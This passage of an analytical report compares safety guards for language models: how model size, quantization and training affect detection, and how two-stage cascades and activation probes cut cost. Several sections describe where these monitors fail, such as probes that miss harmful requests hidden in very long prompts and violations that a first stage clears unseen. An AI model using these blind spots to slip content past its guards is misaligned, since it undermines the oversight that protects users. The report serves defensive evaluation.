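|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 48.37 | 52.85 | 51.01 |
| | 8 billion | 73.14 | 63.08 | 65.95 |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 49.35 | 53.92 | 50.38 |
| | 9 billion | 60.47 | 59.02 | 57.88 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 85.47 | 71.79 | 81.52 |
| | 4 billion | 88.31 | 72.04 | 83.05 |
| | 8 billion | 88.43 | 75.73 | 83.64 |
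| PolyGuard | 0.5 billion | 83.53 | 65.91 | 68.68 |
| | 8 billion | 91.17 | 82.57 | 84.15 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 88.24 | 76.55 | 81.65 |
| | 8 billion | 88.27 | 84.26 | 86.11 |

In every family, the largest version scored higher than the smallest on all three parts, but the gains varied widely. On final answers, PolyGuard gained 15.5 points and Qwen3Guard only 2.1. This is partly because some families span a wider range of sizes, but the gains per doubling of parameters also differed. With each doubling, F1 on final answers rose by about 0.6 points for Qwen3Guard, 1.2 for YuFeng-XGuard, and between 3.5 and 5 for the other three families.

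YuFeng-XGuard is the clearest example of a detection loss that testing only prompts would miss. Its two versions score almost the same on prompts (88.24 and 88.27), but the smaller one is 7.7 points behind on traces and 4.5 behind on answers. Harsh and colleagues tested only prompts, as did Ilin and colleagues, so neither team could have found such a gap. PolyGuard also gained more from size on traces and answers than on prompts. But Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma gained most on prompts, so size doesn't always matter more for outputs.

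The Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma results are also weak evidence because these guards score close to or below what a guard would get by flagging everything. About 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers in TRACE are unsafe, so flagging everything would give an F1 of about 63 on traces and 62 on answers. The smaller Llama Guard 3 and both versions of ShieldGemma score below that. The larger Llama Guard 3 barely exceeds it on traces and beats it by four points on answers. Comparing guards that do this poorly on a test reveals little about what an operator would lose by choosing a smaller version of a good guard. The small PolyGuard isn't far above the flag-everything score either, and an operator who tested it on answers would probably reject it.

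This leaves Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard as the realistic cases. Their smallest versions lose 2 to 4.5 points on answers and 4 to 8 on traces.

A gap of 4.5 points in F1 can mean many more missed violations. The 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard misses 10.6% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 14.8% of safe ones. If the 0.6-billion version wrongly flagged the same share, its F1 of 81.65 would mean it missed about 19% of unsafe answers, or about 1.8 times as many. Its actual false-positive rate may be higher, in which case some of the gap would come from false alarms. Wu and colleagues didn't adjust the guards to a common false-positive rate, so their F1 scores don't show how much of the loss is in recall.

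Size made less difference when YuFeng-XGuard had to name the kind of risk in a prompt. The small version had an F1 of 52.6 on this task and the large one 53.2. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, scored highest, at 62.3.

The advantage of larger versions also disappears on some subsets of the data. On English prompts, the small YuFeng-XGuard scored slightly higher than the large one (87.66 against 87.49). On traces written by Google's Gemma models, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 71.57, four points below the 0.6-billion version. In Alibaba's own test of Qwen3Guard on human-labelled traces, the three sizes scored almost the same in strict mode (83.6, 84.0 and 84.0). Deliberate evasion weakened guards of every size, and larger versions did not reliably resist it better than smaller ones.

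### Labels from a vote of three language models

TRACE's safety labels come from a majority vote of three large language models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5. This could unfairly favor larger guards, which may agree with those models more often because they make similar judgments, including similar mistakes. The labels may also favor guards connected with Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.5-Plus. Alibaba also makes Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard, and PolyGuard is built on its Qwen models.

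Favoritism toward one developer mainly distorts comparisons between model families, because both sizes within a family come from the same developer. A shared habit of judgment that grows stronger with model size would be a bigger problem for the comparison of sizes, and the experiment doesn't rule it out.

Human annotators rechecked the labels on 1,000 of the 5,000 sets. Their agreement with the original labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, which corresponds to agreeing on about 92% of items when the two labels are roughly equally common. The 8% disagreement is larger than the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3Guard on answers. However, random labeling mistakes would lower the scores of both versions and tend to narrow the gap between them, so they are unlikely to have put the larger version ahead in all five families.

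The annotators also chose a risk category and an attack type for each prompt, but Wu and colleagues report only one kappa for all the annotation. Agreement on the reasoning traces alone could be lower, since guards do worst on those and people probably do too.

### Where a very small encoder falls behind

Some developers of small guards report similar losses. *GLiNER Guard* describes encoders with 145 to 209 million parameters. Its developers also call their models GLiGuard, but these are separate from Fastino's GLiGuard. The table compares two of the *GLiNER Guard* encoders with larger guards, using the developers' own F1 scores.

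| Guard | Parameters | StrongREJECT prompts | Aegis 2.0 responses | PolyGuard prompts | PolyGuard responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, compact | 147 million | 98.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 48.5 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 209 million | 99.7 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 58.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 99.5 | 82.7 | 74.7 | 66.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 79.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 95.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 54.7 |

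On StrongREJECT, a set of blatantly harmful requests, the small encoders are within two points of the best guard. On the responses in PolyGuard, a multilingual benchmark released with the guard of that name, Omni is 20 points behind YuFeng-XGuard and the compact model is 31 points behind. The developers acknowledge that larger models still do better on responses, multilingual content and ambiguous cases that depend on a long context, and they recommend sending such cases to a larger guard.

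The number of parameters is only one possible cause of the gap. The developers trained these encoders on inputs of at most 384 tokens, or a few paragraphs, so the guards may miss a violation near the end of a long answer. Their safety training data is mostly in English and Russian, while the PolyGuard guard was built for 17 languages. An encoder of the same size with a longer input and more varied training data might close some of the gap. Omni is also ahead of Llama Guard 4 in every column, although Llama Guard 4 is almost sixty times its size.

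### Compressing a large guard instead of choosing a small one

An operator can also make a guard cheaper by quantizing it, which leaves the number of parameters unchanged. Quantization rounds each parameter to one of a small set of values so that it fits in fewer bits, often 4 instead of the usual 16. A 4-bit model takes up about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one and tends to run faster because the hardware moves less data for every token.

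Rounding introduces errors, and quantization methods differ in how they limit them. Wang and Li used GPTQ, which rounds a model's parameters one layer at a time, in small groups within each layer. After each group, it adjusts the parameters in that layer it hasn't yet rounded so that the layer's output on sample texts changes as little as possible.

Wang and Li report that compressing a guard with 14 billion parameters cut its memory use by a factor of 4.2 and its response time by a factor of 3.7 while preserving over 98% of its accuracy on benchmarks. They describe the result as a model with 3.3 billion parameters, but GPTQ, the compression method, doesn't remove parameters. The figure is probably the size of an uncompressed model that would use the same memory, since 14 divided by 4.2 is about 3.3.

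If the claim holds, it suggests that an operator short of memory should compress a large guard before switching to a small one. Testing this would require comparing the compressed guard with an uncompressed one of about 3 billion parameters trained on the same data. Wang and Li don't report that comparison. They also don't give scores by size to support their statement that detection improved with scale, or scores from before compression to support the 98% figure.

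The paper's numbers call for caution for other reasons too. In its multilingual comparison of prompts, the strict-mode scores for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard are almost identical to those Alibaba published for the 8-billion version. The paper's own guard scores 95.4 on the SafeRLHF benchmark, where no rival exceeds 70.5. Such a large lead on one test could mean that the guard learned how that benchmark labels its items rather than how to detect harm better.

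### What an average of 98% can hide

Suppose the original guard judged 90% of 10,000 test items correctly. A smaller version that keeps 98% of that accuracy would judge 8,820 items correctly instead of 9,000. Wrong verdicts would rise from 1,000 to 1,180, an increase of 18%.

If the 180 additional errors were spread evenly, accuracy would drop by about two points for every language and type of harm. If they all fell on 600 items in less common languages, accuracy on those items would drop by 30 points and the overall figure would still be 98%. In a milder real example, Qwen3Guard's smallest version keeps 98% of the largest one's F1 in English but 86% in the less common languages. That version is a smaller model rather than a compressed one, and rounding may affect different cases, so an operator can't assume that quantization causes losses in the same places.

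Accuracy also counts missed violations and false alarms equally. If half of the 10,000 items were violations, recall would fall by 3.6 points if all 180 new errors were misses, but wouldn't change if the errors were all false alarms.

Even 180 is only a net figure, because compression may correct some of the original guard's mistakes while introducing new ones. A guard that gained 300 correct verdicts and lost 480 would have the same accuracy as one that only lost 180, but it would let through a different set of violations. An operator who had carefully checked the original guard on certain topics would have to check the compressed one on those topics too.

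### Size within a family and across families

The results for and against small guards conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different comparisons. Harsh and colleagues compared guards from many developers and found little relationship between size and recall. Across all 18 guards in TRACE, the correlation between the logarithm of size and F1 on final answers is also weak, at about 0.08 when calculated from the published scores. But within each of the five TRACE families released in several sizes, the largest guard scored higher than the smallest.

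Guards from different developers differ in their training data, their definitions of harm and how readily they flag content, and these differences can matter more than size. On final answers, the 0.6-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard scores almost 19 points higher than the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. Most of these factors stay roughly the same within a model family, so the effect of size is easier to see there.

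The choice of setting can matter more than model size. On ToxicChat, switching the smallest Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode raised its F1 from 65.1 to 77.7, according to Alibaba's figures. Using the 8-billion-parameter version in strict mode raised F1 only to 68.9.

The effect of training data may also depend on model size. YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard use the same Qwen3 base models, but YuFeng-XGuard had 2.8 million training examples and Qwen3Guard had 1.19 million. On final answers, YuFeng-XGuard leads by 0.1 points at 0.6 billion parameters and by 2.5 points at 8 billion. On reasoning traces, it leads by 4.8 and 8.5 points at the same sizes. A small model may be unable to make full use of more training data. If so, Fastino's claim that data quality matters more than scale is incomplete, because the benefit of better data would depend partly on scale. Wu and colleagues caution that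 the two guards also differ in data quality, labelling and training details.

Two other experiments found less benefit from size. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a training method meant to help guards judge content in unfamiliar formats. The 0.6-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard differed only marginally in performance after this training, and the largest didn't consistently beat the middle one. Qwen3Guard also gained the least from size on TRACE's final answers, so the small differences may be specific to that family.

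*PGuard* (2026) tested one training recipe on base models from 8 to 122 billion parameters and found that the benefit of a larger model varied by task. Its guard is added to the main model rather than being a separate model, so the result is less directly relevant to an operator choosing between a small guard and a large one.

Na suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores, and the same could be true of model size. Larger and smaller models in the YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard families perform similarly on ordinary English prompts, but the gap grows on long outputs in one family and on less common languages in the other.

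Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide for choosing between guards from different developers. An operator who replaces the largest version of a guard with the smallest from the same family can expect to lose some detection performance. In TRACE, the loss ranged from 2 to 15 points of F1 on final answers, and the results for one family didn't predict those for another.

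## The view that cheap and expensive guards should be layered

Several large AI companies use a cascade instead of the single guard that both views so far assume. A cheap guard checks everything, and an expensive one checks only what the cheap one flags as suspicious. The cheap guard only has to recognise plainly harmless content and pass on the rest, so it doesn't have to judge difficult cases as well as the expensive one does.

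Layering saves money only if most traffic is harmless. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the model rewrite the last answer in a sample of real, deidentified conversations before release, then labelled the new answers automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations in 100,000. The violation rate across all policies must be higher, and automatic labels can be wrong. But even if violations were twenty times as common, 99% of the outputs would be acceptable, and an expensive guard that checked everything would still have to check them.

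### What two stages cost

Let c₁ be the cost of a check by the first guard, c₂ the cost of a check by the second, and p the share of traffic that the first guard passes on. Every item incurs c₁ and a share p also incurs c₂, so the average cost per item is

**cost = c₁ + p × c₂**

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic use this formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They measure p only on harmless content because they assume violations are too rare to affect the cost.

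If the first guard costs 1 unit per check, the second costs 100, and the first sends 5% of traffic to the second, the average cost is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units, compared with 100 for the second guard alone. Nearly all of that 5% is harmless, and a guard that blocked that much harmless traffic would drive users away. In a cascade, a false alarm from the first guard only triggers a second check, so the operator can set the first guard's threshold low and get high recall from a fairly weak model.

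The cascade is cheaper than the expensive guard alone whenever p is below 1 − c₁/c₂, or 99% in this example. The saving depends on the traffic. A first guard that passes on everything about biology would save a lot on a general chatbot and almost nothing on a service for biology students. The first guard's cost also limits the saving. If it costs a third as much as the second, the cascade can save at most two-thirds of the expensive guard's cost.

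### What two stages catch

In the simplest cascade, whatever the first guard clears goes through without further checks. The system flags a violation only if the first guard passes it on and the second guard then flags it:

**overall recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall on what reaches it**

Suppose the second guard catches 96% of the violations that reach it.

| First-stage recall | Violations passed on, out of 1,000 | Violations flagged | Overall recall |
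|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | 950 | 95.0% |
| 95% | 950 | 912 | 91.2% |

A drop of four points in the first guard's recall raises the number of missed violations from 50 to 88.

A test of the second guard alone measures its recall on all violations, which can differ from its recall on the violations that reach it. The cascade loses the least recall when both guards miss the same violations. Suppose the expensive guard alone would catch 96% of all violations and the first guard misses 5%. If the expensive guard would have caught everything the first one misses, overall recall is 91%. If the first guard's misses include the 4% that the expensive guard would miss anyway, overall recall is 95%.

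A cascade wrongly flags an acceptable output only when both guards do, so it has fewer false positives if the guards make different mistakes. Suppose the expensive guard alone wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, and the first guard clears half of those. The cascade's false-positive rate is then 0.5%. The operator can lower the expensive guard's threshold until the rate is back at 1%, so that this guard catches some violations it missed before. A cascade can therefore have higher recall than the expensive guard alone at the same false-positive rate.

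Cunningham, Peng and colleagues often found a range of settings where their cascade slightly outperformed its strongest classifier. They think the two stages make largely unrelated errors, so a first stage with a low enough threshold removes many more false alarms than real violations.

### How OpenAI layers its checks

OpenAI's most expensive guard is Safety Reasoner, an internal reasoning model that applies a written policy to content, as the company's open gpt-oss-safeguard models also do. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), Safety Reasoner takes too much time and computing power to check everything. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that.

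OpenAI reports that, even with layering, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power in some recent launches. The company often starts a launch with stricter policies and heavy use of Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, gives figures for both stages of the product's biological safeguards. A topical classifier first determines whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines which category of biological threat it falls into, if any, and therefore whether the user may see it. The system runs on all of the product's traffic and checks user messages, calls to external tools, and final outputs.

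| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Recognise content about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Recognise dangerous content within biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recalls, which gives 80.4%, doesn't estimate how much the system catches, because OpenAI measured the classifier on data resembling ordinary traffic and the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including some that an earlier version had missed. The monitor's recall on typical violations is probably higher.

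To apply the formula, an operator also needs the first stage's recall on violating content alone, but the classifier's 96% covers all biology, from school homework to weapons. Dangerous requests may be easier to recognise as biology than a passing mention of vitamins, or harder if users avoid technical terms. OpenAI's two figures don't show which is true.

OpenAI continued to layer its safeguards in 2026. *Path to Astra* lists the model's own refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection. But according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models, OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misaligned behaviour, not just suspicious traffic, although this takes significant computing power.

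### Checks that finish after the answer appears

OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user gets the answer before the check finishes. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, the check can't be delayed, so Safety Reasoner evaluates outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time.

Delayed checking reduces waiting time but not computation. The guard flags the same outputs as before, so recall doesn't fall, but the user may read an answer before the guard flags it. The operator can still remove the answer, end the conversation or ban the account.

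Whether delayed checks are enough depends on the harm. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI argues that someone trying to cause severe biological harm would need weeks or months of persistent requests. If so, a ban soon after the first dangerous answer could still prevent the harm. But when someone in crisis asks about methods of suicide, a single answer may be enough to lead to harm. Operators should therefore count the violations they blocked separately from those they found afterwards, because a single recall figure would combine the two.

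### Probes: a first stage inside the main model

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 include activation classifiers, which researchers usually call probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes a text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

**score = σ(w · x + b)**

where x is the list of activations for a token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The developer trains the weights on examples of harmful and harmless text and combines the scores for individual tokens into one for the whole text.

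Probes add very little computation because they reuse activations the main model already computes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate the computation needed for a model with 46 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide. A probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

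Using a probe requires access to the main model's activations, which operators who reach the model through another company's service normally don't have. A probe's weights also fit only one model, so the developer has to train a new probe whenever the main model changes.

Three of the four main studies of probes as first stages come from companies testing their own systems. The fourth, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), comes from researchers at LASR Labs and several universities. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations with potentially serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. This task differs from finding violations, but the method is the same.

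At a false-positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%, so the probe would be a poor replacement for that monitor. The probe caught far more at false-positive rates of 20 to 40%, which the researchers consider acceptable for a first stage. But a first stage that sends 30% of traffic to the second stage would raise the average cost in the earlier example from 6 units to 31.

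Their cascades typically matched a monitor's performance at a half to a third of its cost. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, used alone. These savings may not carry over to real traffic, because half of the test items were high-stakes and the routing rule depends on that balance. The rule sends the expensive monitor the items whose probe scores rank closest to the median. In a balanced test, the median falls near the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary items, where the probe is least certain. If only one item in 1,000 were high-stakes, the items around the median would be ordinary ones, and the rule would send the wrong cases.

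### Anthropic's move to a cheaper first stage

Anthropic calls its guards Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the compute these classifiers need. They tested their approaches on roughly 6,500 harmful prompts about biological weapons and a set of harmless prompts, many chosen to look suspicious. In the two-stage designs, the second stage was always a classifier as large as the main model. The first stage was a small separate classifier, a probe, or a version of the main model with only its last layer retrained.

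On their own, the best probes detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, and the retrained layer did about as well as one 25% of the main model's size. Yet both worked well as first stages, cutting computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. This is good evidence that the first guard can be much weaker than the second. The exact saving is less certain, because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential and the published compute figures are only illustrative.

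Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then built cascades for production use. They compared four systems, three of them with guards that judge each answer together with the prompt. The last column shows how often paid testers found a serious failure, meaning a single approach that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused | Serious failures found |
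|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade with a small guard first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost formula accounts for much of the saving. In the first cascade, the small guard used about a third as much compute as the second guard and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the second guard's compute, so layering roughly halved compute use. Most of the rest of the drop from 150 to 27.8 came from a newer second guard and more efficient software. The first stage now made up about 77% of the total, so a lighter one could save much more. In the second cascade, the probe used almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, for an average of 0.055. This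 is about an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the eightfold reduction the team reports.

Anthropic says its original classifiers increased computation by 23.7%, while the new system increases it by about 1%. The original classifiers also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new system refuses 0.05% of all traffic, and some of those refusals are presumably correct, so its rate of false refusals must be even lower. Since the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, the second stage clears about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe flags.

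Anthropic's results for detection are less conclusive than those for cost. The final cascade had only one serious failure in 198,000 queries, so the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries. That range includes the oldest system's rate of 0.019, so the test doesn't establish that the final cascade is better. The first cascade and the single guard for the whole exchange had almost identical failure rates, but the cascade had only five failures and the single guard only two, so the cascade's true rate could be several times higher or lower than the single guard's.

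Anthropic's final cascade also differs from the simple kind because it keeps the probe's score. When the probe sends an exchange to the second guard, the system averages their scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the guard's at 45%. On about 7,000 test exchanges, the probe and a separate guard together let through fewer harmful answers than either alone. The probe's scores also agreed less closely with the separate guard's than two separate guards' scores did with each other. Averaging can therefore improve decisions on exchanges that reach the second guard, but it can't catch harmful ones that the probe has already cleared.

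### Probes that fail on long prompts

Google DeepMind uses probes to find requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, paired them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that they prompted to act as a guard. Their cascade has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and passes on only the uncertain prompts in between. The recall formula changes accordingly:

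**overall recall = share flagged by the probe + share passed on × second-stage recall**

Both shares are of all violating prompts. This kind of cascade can catch violations the expensive guard would miss, but the expensive guard never checks false alarms that score above the upper threshold.

When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either guard alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The two figures probably describe different settings, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, unless those prompts were unusually short. The team warns that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cascade's error may be no lower than Flash's.

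The error measure also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed violations. Kramár and colleagues state that the cascade also misses fewer attacks than Flash, but the chart they cite for this plots the weighted error.

The results for individual guards show how a first stage could fail without changing the average much. The test includes long prompts that contain a harmful request among up to about a million tokens of computer code, and conversations that become harmful only after several turns.

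| Guard | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, conversations | Wrongly flagged, ordinary short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper model | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring short passage | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| Probe using a learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% |
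| Probe using a plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% |

Even the plain-average probe seems a reasonable first stage for short prompts, but it misses almost every harmful long one, because a few harmful sentences barely change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The best of these probes avoids this by scoring every run of ten tokens and keeping the highest score. It matches Flash on short prompts and beats it on long ones, but it misses about twice as many harmful conversations as Flash does.

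These are miss rates at the threshold for blocking. A first stage would have a lower threshold and miss less, but probably not enough to make the plain average usable, because a threshold low enough to catch a diluted signal would also send many harmless prompts to the second stage. Training on long prompts also works. It reduced the weighted-average probe's miss rate on them to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

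### When a cascade hides the loss

The expensive second guard's record doesn't include the violations that the first guard cleared. In the earlier example, an operator who checks every item passed to the second guard would find that it caught 96% of the violations among them, whether the first guard's recall was 99% or 95%. To find the 10 or 50 violations that the first guard cleared, the operator would also have to sample the traffic it let through. If the first guard misses 5% of violations, overall recall can't exceed 95%, even with a perfect second guard.

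The loss can also grow unnoticed. If users of a coding assistant begin to paste in whole projects, a probe that averages over all tokens will miss more violations and may also send fewer prompts to the expensive guard. The operator would then see a lower bill and fewer refusals, which would look like an improvement.

A cascade is most likely to catch as much as the second guard would alone when the first guard has a simpler task, such as recognising a topic, and its developer has measured how many violating items it catches for each language, prompt length and type of harm. Results on a fixed test set are weaker evidence when people deliberately search for content that the first guard clears. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give this caveat about their own results, because a prompt that gets past the first guard never reaches the second.

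The first guard also has to cover the same policy as the second. Suppose the operator of a ride-booking assistant forbids medical advice but gives that rule only to the second, more expensive guard. If the first guard checks only for weapons, hate and self-harm, it will clear a helpful answer about blood pressure tablets, and the second guard will never check that answer.

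## Whether small guards can apply an operator's own rules

Most of the evidence so far concerns general lists of harms, which a guard can learn in training. To check for non-compliance, a guard has to take a rule it may never have seen and work out what the rule forbids, what it exempts, and whether the content breaks it. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent whose rules forbid alcohol, more than one cake, and a total above $200. A bottle of wine isn't harmful, and a second cake breaks a rule only because the agent has already bought one. To enforce the budget, the guard has to add up the prices.

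Larger models generally follow unfamiliar instructions better, which could leave small guards further behind on an operator's own rules than they were on general harms in TRACE. Several developers argue that training a small model specifically to apply written rules can make up for its size.

### Reading the rule or guessing from the content

A guard can score well on a test of custom policies without using them if most of the violating items also look harmful. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) checked for this by deleting from each policy only the rules that an item broke. The item then complied with the remaining rules, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe.

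Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, gave the new correct verdict for 64% of these items, and a version that writes out its reasoning did so for 82%. DynaGuard-8B, whose developers trained it for custom policies, did so for only 36%. The 64% probably overstates how well plain Qwen3-4B applies the rules, because it calls most violations safe even with the full policy. But the reasoning version and DynaGuard-8B had almost the same F1 with the full policy (55.1 and 56.6), so the gap between 82% and 36% is better evidence that DynaGuard often judges the content without applying the rules. DynaGuard's accuracy on another test also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, although the order of the rules doesn't change what they forbid.

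Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a training method meant to prevent this. CoPE is a 9-billion-parameter guard from the company Zentropi. Its developers wrote policies on seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each subject they started with a moderate policy and made four more, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one protected group from a hate-speech policy.

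The same post therefore appears in the training data with opposite labels under different policies. A model that learned to recognise hateful posts in general would get many of these examples wrong, so a model has to read the policy to do well.

The method requires policies that give one clear answer for each post. The team had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, then used a moderation tool built on GPT-4 to label the same posts under both wordings. People reviewed only the posts where the two labels differed and revised the policy to remove the ambiguity. The team repeated this process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

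The table gives F1 scores on the developers' own test sets. GPT-4o is a general model that OpenAI released in 2024.

| Subject | CoPE, 9 billion | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 73 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 50 |

CoPE leads the general model of similar size by 18 to 41 points. Some of that lead may come from its base model, Gemma 2, which Chakrabarti and colleagues didn't test without the extra training. CoPE leads GPT-4o partly because GPT-4o was less strict. On harassment, GPT-4o made no false alarms but caught only 17% of violations, so it was applying a far narrower reading of the policy than the one behind the labels. But a tool built on GPT-4 supplied most of the labels, which should have favoured GPT-4o if anything.

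### Size with and without specialised training

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. In its hardest test, the guard receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the guard labels it correctly under every policy. The report also gives F1 scores on OpenAI's 2022 moderation benchmark and on ToxicChat.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
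|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before guard training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before guard training | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

Errors add up quickly across policies, so a score below 50% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If each item came with ten policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 92.6% accuracy on each policy and 43.6% to about 92.0%. OpenAI doesn't give the actual number of policies.

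Training made far more difference than size. It added 11.5 points to the smaller model's score and 13.8 to the larger one's, while the larger model led by only 0.4 points before training and 2.7 after. Even the 2.7-point lead may be due to chance, which can't be ruled out because OpenAI doesn't give the number of test items. If the models had been tested on separate samples, a gap that size would need about 2,600 items per model to reach conventional statistical significance. Fewer might be enough, since both models judged the same items.

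This is also a weak test of whether size matters, because the larger guard uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token. The equal scores on the two public sets add little evidence on operators' own rules, because those sets mostly measure general harms. Safety Reasoner is within two points of the open guards on both sets, yet it leads them by 6 to 9 points when several policies apply at once. That lead may come from greater overall capability or from a better fit to OpenAI's policies.

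DynaGuard also comes in two sizes, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested both on GuardSet-X, where exactly one rule decides each item, and the F1 scores were 79.3 for the smaller version and 79.7 for the larger. They also used an altered version of DynaBench, where the guard has to pick the relevant rules from a list that averages about 14, and the scores were 53.2 and 56.6. Doubling the size therefore added 0.4 points on GuardSet-X and 3.4 points on the harder test.

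Wen and colleagues compared a much wider range of model sizes. Their benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, has nearly 60,000 pairs, each made up of a rule and a written log of a web agent's actions. GPT-4o drafted the rules from the logs. One rule forbids clicking "Delete" without an earlier confirmation step. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on most of these pairs to make PolicyGuard-4B, which is unrelated to the PolyGuard family in TRACE.

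| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | F1 | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 60.7% | 27.7 | 44 ms |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 66.5% | 42.2 | 85 ms |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 90.5% | 88.8 | 305 ms |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 78.8% | 77.6 | 71 ms |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 89.6% | 87.7 | 51 ms |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 88.5% | 85.2 | 74 ms |
| Qwen3, before training | 4 billion | 69.0% | 53.5 | 26 ms |
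| PolicyGuard-4B | 4 billion | 90.1% | 87.6 | 22.5 ms |

Without specialised training, small guards are much less accurate than large ones at applying an operator's own rules. A guard that never flagged anything would be right about 58% of the time, and the smallest Llama model is only slightly more accurate than that. Specialised training raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 21 points, almost to the level of the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

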